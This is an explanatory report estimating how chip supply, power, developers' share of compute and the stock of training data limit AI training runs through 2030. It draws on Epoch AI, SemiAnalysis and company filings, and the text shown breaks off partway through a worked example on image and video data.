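Nvidia's B300 accounted for most of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Each B300 has eight 36 GB memory stacks and two dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print (26 by 33 mm). About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, and yield is the share of them that work.

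The table shows how many B300s the world could have made in 2025 if all of each supply had gone to B300s. Epoch AI estimated the supplies, giving HBM in dollars. The 70% yield, the HBM price of $12 per GB and the 14 chips per packaging wafer are illustrative.

| Supply | World total, 2025 | Needed per B300 | B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3–5 nm) | 3.35 million wafers | 1/21 of a wafer | 70 million |
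| HBM | 73 million stacks | 8 stacks | 9 million |
| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 1/14 of a wafer | 8 million |

Packaging and memory limited chip production almost equally, while logic production could have supplied eight times as many chips. Even if the yield were halved, logic production could still have supplied far more chips than packaging or memory allowed.

### Packaging eased, and memory did not

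Epoch AI reached the same result from actual sales. In March 2026 it estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. It took chip numbers mainly from company accounts and inferred the logic supply from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, the HBM supply from Micron's statements about the size of the market, and packaging capacity from trade reports. The shares are approximate because none of these companies publishes the quantities directly.

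AI chips use a small share of logic wafers, and phones and PCs use most of the rest, so AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. HBM and advanced packaging have few other buyers, so their supply to AI chips can grow only if manufacturers add capacity.

TSMC expanded packaging from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. It puts the four designers' share at 80–85% after the bottleneck eased. HBM was then in the shortest supply. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

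Each new chip also tends to carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as its earlier H200. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Memory makers produce fewer bits when they switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Chiam, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could reach four with the newest generation. Ordinary DRAM has also become so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM does under existing contracts, so buyers would probably have to pay more in the 2027 contracts to get extra HBM. The article was published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chip supply chains.

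Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and the ones they have since begun will not add much supply before late 2027 or 2028.

### Why logic wafers may be next

In 2026 the main AI chip families moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an improved 5 nm process, but their successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm, as do Google's and Amazon's latest chips. These 3 nm chips now compete with each other and with new phone processors for the same wafers.

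Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the processors and network chips that accompany AI chips in a server. At 86%, little capacity is left to take from other customers, so logic chip production no longer has the slack that made it a mild constraint in 2025.

TSMC could shift some wafers from phones to AI chips sooner, because expensive memory is reducing phone sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 3 nm wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Those chips would fill about 2 GW of data centers, if there were enough HBM.

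TSMC has been slow to expand. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. It is now running its 3 nm lines beyond their rated capacity and has no free cleanroom, the dust-free factory space that new machines need. Chiam and colleagues don't expect it to meet demand in the next two years. They also think TSMC is matching its packaging plans to its wafer supply, since packaging lines are useless without dies to package. TSMC can send some packaging work to other firms, but it has few alternatives for 3 nm wafers.

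A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and then the owner has to install and tune the machines. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a new factory takes four to five years from the start of construction to its first wafers. At that pace, a plant that TSMC begins in 2027 would produce its first wafers in 2031 or 2032, so most of the wafers for 2030 will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

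### The machines behind the wafers

The finest layers of a modern chip require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, at $300–400 million each. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, argued in March 2026 that these machines will set the limit on AI computing by the end of the decade. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, worked it out as follows:

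1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM.
2. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers raise the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore occupies about 3.5 machines for a year.
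4. Chipmakers have 250–300 EUV machines. ASML makes about 70 a year, and Patel expects it to reach slightly over 100 by 2030, when the total would be about 700.

If each gigawatt of annual output takes 3.5 machines, 700 machines could make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Patel put additions in 2026 at 20–30 GW. His gigawatts count only IT power, so the sites would need 20–30% more power in total.

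ASML has since planned a faster expansion. In July ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines for 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would bring it to about 85. It told investors that its planned expansion in 2027 and 2028 needs no new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Another 30% in 2028 would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year, passing Patel's figure for the end of the decade two years early. If ASML then stayed at 110 a year, the total in 2030 would be about 755 machines, enough for about 215 GW. The faster expansion adds less than a tenth to the total because existing machines make up so much of it.

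Demand already exceeds what ASML plans to make in 2027 and 2028, according to a headline on its third-quarter results in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. ASML has missed targets before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML planned for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, about 40% more than its capacity in 2026. Weak orders from chipmakers may explain part of that shortfall.

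However, factories may limit logic chip production more than the machines do. Two hundred gigawatts of Rubin chips would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, more than three times the world's output of 3–5 nm wafers in 2025. Without enough factories to hold them, 700 machines could not reach Patel's total.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how many chips a single training run could use in 2030. It took the following steps:

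1. It estimated that production of AI processor dies would grow 30–100% a year, from TSMC's and AMD's sales forecasts and plans for packaging and HBM.
2. It checked this against logic. TSMC and its competitors were making 100,000–330,000 leading-edge wafers a month, and Epoch AI assumed growth of 5–20% a year. The total by 2030 would be 10–37 million wafers, with about 20% going to AI chips.
3. It assumed that one developer would own 10–40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training.
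4. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months.

Epoch AI's median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. It also calculated an upper bound of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, which assumes that TSMC uses all its capacity at 5 nm and below for AI chips.

Several of the inputs have aged badly:

| Input | 2024 assumption | What has happened |
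|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity | Up 60% a year to 2026 | Up about 160% in 2024 and 90% in 2025 |
| HBM | Up 45–60% a year | Market value up 94% in 2025 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | 20% | 12% in 2025, but 86% of 3 nm expected in 2027 |
| Leading-edge wafers a month | 100,000–330,000 | About 280,000 in 2025 |

Epoch AI underestimated growth in packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two supplies it considered tightest, though part of the rise in HBM's value came from higher prices. Its estimate of current wafer output was good, but its assumption that AI would use a fifth of leading-edge wafers now looks much too low for the later years. Because of that assumption, it missed how soon chipmakers would run short of logic capacity.

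The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI. It grew about sixfold in 2023. The 2024 forecast counted dies, not computing power, so the 2.5-fold figure can't be compared with it directly. Blackwell is 2.53 times as fast as the H100 but uses two dies instead of one, so each die is only about a quarter faster. Most of the growth in computing power therefore came from making more dies, and their number probably grew at least as fast as the top of the forecast's 30–100% range.

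Juniewicz and You found signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect the lull before Rubin, for which Nvidia had recorded no sales by the end of July. Growth in the third quarter varied among designers. Shipments of Google's chips by its partner Broadcom doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

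### Can the trend last until 2030?

The world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI also reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so chipmakers probably added about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If annual output grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly a billion H100-equivalents by 2030.

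The two supply limits can be put in the same units. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, a megawatt of new chips in 2030 would provide about 4,500. The table also assumes that a gigawatt of chips will still require 55,000 advanced wafers and that all advanced wafers go to AI.

| Basis | AI chips made in 2030 | H100-equivalents |
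|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5-fold a year continues | – | About 1 billion |
| Patel's EUV limit | 200 GW | 900 million |
| Wafer output grows 20% a year from 2025 | 150 GW | 680 million |
| Wafer output grows 5% a year from 2025 | 80 GW | 350 million |

The trend would therefore run into a wafer shortage in about 2029 or 2030, unless TSMC and its competitors expand faster than Epoch AI assumed, which they might. Epoch AI calculated that wafer capacity could grow 27% a year if TSMC increased its capital spending by 50% a year. With 27% annual growth, output in 2030 would be about 11 million wafers, almost exactly what Patel's 200 GW requires. But phones and PCs will still need some wafers, so the figures in the bottom two rows are also too high for their growth rates.

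Even the lowest figure would allow a very large run. Epoch AI estimated that 2e29 FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, or 3–6% of a year's output in the bottom two rows. Its median of 100 million, enough for a run of 9e29 FLOP, would take 15–29%, so a run of that size would depend much more on how companies divide the chips among themselves.

### Is the limit chips or power?

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. Patel expects chips to run short first. He agrees that power and data centers held back AI computing in 2025, but says their suppliers can respond within a year or two, while the chip industry needs much longer.

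Patel's case on power rests on the number of alternatives to large gas turbines. SemiAnalysis follows 16 suppliers of gas-fired generators, including converted aircraft and ship engines, and has found data center orders totaling hundreds of gigawatts. Patel thinks batteries and plants that run only at peak hours could free another 20% of the US grid, or about 200 GW, though he concedes that the regulation would be difficult. Like Epoch AI, he thinks developers can afford more expensive power, since doubling the cost of an H100's power would add only about ten cents to the $1.40 an hour it costs to own and run the chip.

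The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the industry had always found a way around predictions of a firm limit on AI computing. He suggested several ways around a shortage of 3 nm wafers, such as having TSMC make AI chips in its older 7 nm factories, as Chinese chipmakers do, because much of the progress since Nvidia's 7 nm A100 came from better design. The analyst replied that comparing peak speeds understates what is lost by using older chips. Data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so a model running on many chips wastes more time if they are smaller and slower. On some open models, he said, Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high.

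That example partly supports the objection. Both generations use versions of the same manufacturing process, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. The analyst acknowledged that designers could apply some of these improvements to a new 7 nm chip, but he thought many would not carry over. The comparison also measures how quickly a model answers users. Older chips could be at less of a disadvantage in pre-training, where developers care less about the delay for any one token.

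Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM looks less promising. Each wafer would yield three or four times as many bits, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of a chip's edge moves at most 0.13 terabytes a second.

Part of Patel's EUV limit comes from suppliers' decisions. ASML and Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, have not tried to expand as fast as AI developers would like because earlier booms ended badly. Patel thinks they could not expand quickly even if they tried, since few specialists can make the mirrors and light sources. ASML's July plan suggests that they can expand somewhat faster than he expected.

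Listeners who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website mostly accepted his argument. One doubted there would be enough demand, because language models make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Another warned that governments might restrict data centers if AI makes electricity and electronics more expensive. Such restrictions are already visible in Texas and would make power the limit again.

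Patel's argument is also about the whole industry. Two hundred gigawatts of chips a year can go to hundreds of sites, each with its own generators. A developer that wants 5 GW for one run needs only a few percent of the world's chips but has to find all that power at one site, or at a few sites with fast links between them. Chips could therefore limit total AI computing in 2030 while power still limits the largest run.

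## What share of the world's AI chips can one run use?

Chipmakers could produce several hundred million H100-equivalents in 2030, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million. Whether a developer can put that many to work on one model depends on how companies divide the world's chips among themselves. It also depends on how each company divides its own chips between customers, experiments and the run:

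run's share of world capacity = developer's share × part not serving customers × part of the remainder that the run uses

Epoch AI guessed in a 2024 study that the best-supplied developer would control about a third of US AI data center power and could put 80% of it into a single run, so one run could use 26% of that power. For its chip forecast, it used the same 80% and a developer's share of 10–40% of chips. Neither estimate deducted anything for experiments. Current figures for these three factors are mostly lower.

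### How much the leading developers have

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the AI computing capacity then operating worldwide. The conversion works as follows:

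1. Epoch AI assumes that the 1.9 GW is IT power.
2. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that its mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales. One gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would therefore be worth 1.3 million H100-equivalents with only the older chip and 2.3 million with only the newer one. The actual mix falls in between.
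3. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but customers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 1.25–2.19 million for OpenAI. The main risk is that OpenAI meant total site power, which would cut the estimate by up to 30%. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and the hourly price of chips gives 1.64 million. Neither estimate includes the servers on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by as much as 25%, but OpenAI can't reassign them to research.

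For the other developers the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, to which the last two columns add each developer's share of world capacity:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
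| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% | 51% |

In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five together probably used less than half of the world's capacity. Based on the September medians, their share is also below half if installation takes one quarter, but about half if it takes two.

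A company can own far more chips than its AI developers use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but about half of its capacity goes to cloud customers, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own about two-thirds of the total, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from such companies. Google could in principle give DeepMind a much larger share than any developer has now, but it would have to turn away cloud customers, including Anthropic.

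### Chips that serve customers

Epoch AI's 80% came from a rule of thumb that a developer should use about as much computing to run a model as to train it. If each new model takes four times as much computing to train as the last, the developer presumably needs one unit to serve the current model for every four it uses to train the next, so training takes four-fifths, or 80%, of the total.

OpenAI was close to that in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on serving customers, so 74% of the total went to R&D. The R&D figure is approximate because the reports gave research computing as a $1 billion charge spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. By 2025 the split between R&D and serving customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI.

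At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of computing costs spent on serving customers has fallen. Its October 2026 IPO prospectus puts computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this served paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes Anthropic's staff working with Claude, so training and experiments took only part of that share.

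Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the share of a developer's compute that serves customers will keep shrinking. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, he said the typical split in August 2026 was 60% for R&D and 40% for customers. He argues that as each megawatt serving customers earns more, a developer needs fewer such megawatts to pay for its research. His interviewer objected that shareholders would resist. If a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year, a company with 20 GW that moves another tenth of its capacity into training gives up $200 billion a year in revenue.

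Patel argues that the shift has begun because Anthropic's revenue growth slowed over the summer while its capacity kept rising. Lower prices or stronger competition could also explain the slowdown. But Anthropic's accounts do show that R&D took a growing share of its computing while revenue rose 14-fold.

### Experiments and the final run

Most R&D computing goes to something other than the runs that produce released models. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the company's R&D computing bill.

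GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at a rental price of $1.50–3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of each range (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12) give a cost of about $390 million.

A run that takes a tenth of a developer's spending for the year can still use a large share of its chips while it trains, because it lasts only a few months. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 390,000 a year later, so it probably had around 200,000 in mid-2024. If so, GPT-4.5 would have used 20–50% of OpenAI's chips during training.

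Anthropic seems to have used a smaller share of its capacity for Mythos, its most capable model. Patel says pre-training took less than 200 MW for about two months, when the company had well over a gigawatt. That is at most 14% of the 1.4 GW that Anthropic had at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo. With a chip mix like OpenAI's and 40% utilization, 200 MW for 60 days gives about 8e26 FLOP, only about 1.5 times the estimate for Grok 4. Patel is an outside analyst, and the figure covers only pre-training, but it suggests that leading developers could already train much larger models than they do.

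He says developers don't because they find it hard to gather enough chips in one place or to coordinate several clusters, and because generating more attempts during reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily improve the model. They also need experiments to decide what the large run should contain.

Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings and found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D computing costs. Only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, and it drops to about 12% without the company's video models, whose training costs are very uncertain.

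All these percentages are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### What this does to the ceiling

If OpenAI had used half of its R&D chips for one run at the end of 2025, the run would have had less than 3% of the world's capacity (11% × 50% × 50%). Epoch AI's 2024 assumption for power was 26%.

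The same deductions lower the ceiling for 2030. The table starts from Epoch AI's median estimate of the chip limit, 9e29 FLOP, and varies only how the developer divides its chips.

| Serving customers | Experiments and other work | The run | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 9e29 FLOP |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 5.6e29 FLOP |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 3.4e29 FLOP |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.8e29 FLOP |
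| 34% | 52% | 14% (as for Mythos) | 1.6e29 FLOP |

Using chips to serve customers is unlikely by itself to lower the chip ceiling to 2e29 FLOP. For the ceiling to fall that far, a run would have to use only 18% of the developer's chips, which is plausible if the developer also uses most of its research chips for experiments.

A developer has more control over its experiments than over the supply of chips. It can stop most experiments for three months to free chips for one run, but it would fall behind on the next model. A company that raised the share of its chips used for its largest run from 14% to 80% could make that run almost six times as large with the same chips.

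### Room to grow faster than the world

The world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. A developer's capacity can grow faster than the world's only if its share of the total rises, and that share can't exceed 100%.

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic together. Suppose they have 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

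share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches 84% after five. Counting from May 2026, it would be about 75% at the end of 2030. If all five leading developers grew at that pace from their combined 38–51% at the end of 2025, they would need the whole world's capacity sometime between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

After that, a developer's computing can grow only as fast as the world's, unless it takes chips from a rival. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Computing would still grow without that increase in spending, since chips would keep improving and even flat spending would add to the stock for some years.

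Both companies plan to keep increasing their share. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If the figure is 12 GW, its power would grow about 2.5 times a year. Patel estimates that the two companies will take about 30% of the capacity added in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. He says they could control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

That claim depends heavily on 2028. Patel expects the world to add 30, 50 and 70 GW in the three years through 2028, bringing the total to just over 200 GW. If the two companies took 30%, 45% and 75% of these additions, they would have about 88 GW, or 44% of the power. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so that share of the power could provide most of the FLOP. If they took 45% again in 2028, they would have only about a third of the power.

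Patel himself doubts that the two companies can get 70–80% of the new capacity at anything like current prices. Computing typically rents for $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and he thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell that much. He also thinks that if rules or safety concerns kept the best models off the market, the two companies would have less of the revenue that lets them outbid everyone else.

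Even in his forecast, the share is divided between two companies. If they were about equal in 2028, each would have 17–22% of the world's power, well within the 10–40% range that Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

### The shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Lennart Heim said in the same article that companies preferred limits to higher prices because everyone could then keep some access.

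Anthropic's customers and researchers were competing for the same chips. The company scheduled training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, and says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. So far, the shortage has not forced Anthropic to give up most of its research capacity to customers. It spent at least two-thirds of its computing budget on R&D and internal use in the first half of the year.

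During the shortage, a developer can also gain share by renting chips from a competitor. In the spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025, while the world's total stayed the same. SpaceXAI gave up about half of the capacity it had been using. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than its cloud computing bill for 2025.

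Rental prices rose for most of the year, with an increase of about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI. By October, the rent for an H100 was up 35% since January and the rent for an H200 was up 160%, according to figures from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, said on 21 October that it expected to sell all its 2027 capacity, as Ko reported in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Both companies have an interest in strong demand.

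Within weeks, in November, the market had a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were trying to get rid of rented servers they no longer needed. SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by as much as 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in josiahwaters' *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026).

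Cheaper chips would make it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their shares, if they still want to. Anthropic's lease with SpaceXAI will be an early test. Its fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

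## Will training data run out before hardware does?

A developer with the power and chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP also needs enough data to train on. Under the compute-optimal rule, T tokens can support a run of up to 0.3 × T² FLOP, so 30 times as much text allows a run 900 times as large. A 2e29 FLOP run therefore needs about 820 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

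### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) used Google's search index as a measure of the public web in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures for 2024. They estimated that the index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index would hold about 440 trillion tokens. When they simulated the calculation over the full range of each input, the median was 510 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the index, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

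An upper limit on the text available for training can be calculated from how much internet users write. They uploaded an estimated 180–500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling that by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gives 3,100 trillion tokens, including text that search engines can't reach.

| What counts | Tokens (median) | 95% range | Largest compute-optimal run at the median |
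|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130T | 100–260T | 5e27 FLOP |
| Indexed web | 510T | 130–2,100T | 8e28 FLOP |
| Whole web | 3,100T | 1,900–5,200T | 3e30 FLOP |

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI used 500T tokens for the indexed web after removing duplicates, which would limit training on text to about 8e28 FLOP. Its low estimate of 100T tokens includes only collections like Common Crawl, and its high estimate of 3,000T also includes private data. This 30-fold range in tokens produces a 900-fold range in FLOP, from 3e27 to 3e30.

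Epoch AI expected the stock of usable training data to grow about 7% a year, enough to add half by 2030 and raise the ceiling on training compute to about 1.7e29 FLOP. Training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that they would most likely catch up with the usable stock in 2028, and almost certainly by 2032.

Published dataset sizes fit that forecast so far, though the leading developers don't publish theirs. In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov gives 36T tokens for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40T for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both released that year. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a dataset of 40T tokens in 2025 would reach 500T in early 2028.

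Developers can also use a lot of text without a very large training run. Llama 4 Scout was pre-trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, but because it has only 17 billion active parameters, this took about 4e24 FLOP, a tenth of the larger model's total. Training a small model on far more text than the compute-optimal rule recommends, known as overtraining, makes it cheaper to serve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if frontier developers overtrained fivefold, they would use up the stock a year earlier, at about 6e27 FLOP.

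### Filtering and repetition

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or bad writing. Villalobos and colleagues judged from other researchers' filtering experiments that developers can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much. Keeping only a fifth of the text would lower the ceiling 25-fold. Training on the remaining text five times would restore it if repeated text were as useful as new text. Epoch AI assumed that these two effects cancel out, so its 500T estimate already depends on repetition.

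*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating data helps, with diminishing returns, and that adding programming code stretches the data by a further factor of two. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, using each token once for some models and making up to 16 passes over a smaller set for others. They then calculated how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model.

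A second pass over the same text was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Training on the same text five times is therefore worth less than having five times as much text.

Chai and Xiong also studied how best to train on a fixed amount of text. Increasing both the model's size and the number of passes over the text helped up to five or six passes. Beyond that, extra compute made the model worse, however they divided it between size and passes. With a billion unique tokens, the best model had 297 million parameters and read the text 5.6 times. If the same proportions held for 100T good tokens, a fifth of the indexed web, the largest useful run would have about 30T parameters and take 1e29 FLOP. This estimate is close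 to Epoch AI's 8e28, but it extrapolates from a dataset 100,000 times smaller.

Better training methods can get a little more out of the available text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input during training, which made repeated data about as useful as 1.3 times as much unique text. That would raise the ceiling by a factor of 1.7.

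Developers can also loosen their filters. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that one widely used filter keeps only 2.4% of a raw web crawl of 280T tokens, or about 7T. Even five passes over 7T tokens would make a smaller run than Grok 4's. In their experiments, training once on the unfiltered crawl gave a better model than training 32 times on the filtered text. They think a moderate filter with a few passes would probably beat both.

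### Private text and copyright

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000T tokens, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Even if one developer could use all of this text, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Competing companies own the platforms, the average post is lower quality than the average web page, and training on private messages would violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits. Hiring people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 90T tokens a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

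In 2024 Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to shrink the public stock of training data much. An individual blogger would struggle to prove that a developer had used a particular page, and large publishers can sell licences instead of suing, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media did with OpenAI. Epoch expected copyright to matter more for books and reputable news, which are scarce and especially useful for training.

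Two early US rulings are broadly consistent with that view. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In the same week Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but warned that training on books without permission would often be unlawful because models could flood the market with competing works. Both are trial court decisions, which don't bind other judges.

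At the settlement's price of $3,000 a book, developers couldn't easily buy a much larger stock of books. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, 1T tokens would cost $30 billion. A negotiated licence could cost much less, because the settlement price was compensation for piracy. A ruling against training on ordinary web pages would be far more damaging, since the 500,000 or so books in the settlement contain only about 0.01% as many tokens as the indexed web.

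### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10T images and 10T seconds of video. Its central guess, based on an efficient method of encoding images, was that each image or second of video is worth 22 text tokens. That adds about 400T tokens to the text supply and raises the ceiling on training runs from 8e28 to about 2.4e29 FLOP. But plausible values run from 2 tokens, roughly the information in a two-word caption, to 290, the size of a detailed encoding, so the same images and video could be worth anywhere from 40T to 5,800T tokens.

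Uncertainty about the size of the web, filtering and repetition widens the range further. Epoch AI's estimate for all media is 450T to 23,000T tokens, a factor of about 50. Squaring that gives a range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. It illustrated the high end as follows:

1. The indexed web holds 2,000T tokens of text. Images and video add 40T items at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6,000T.
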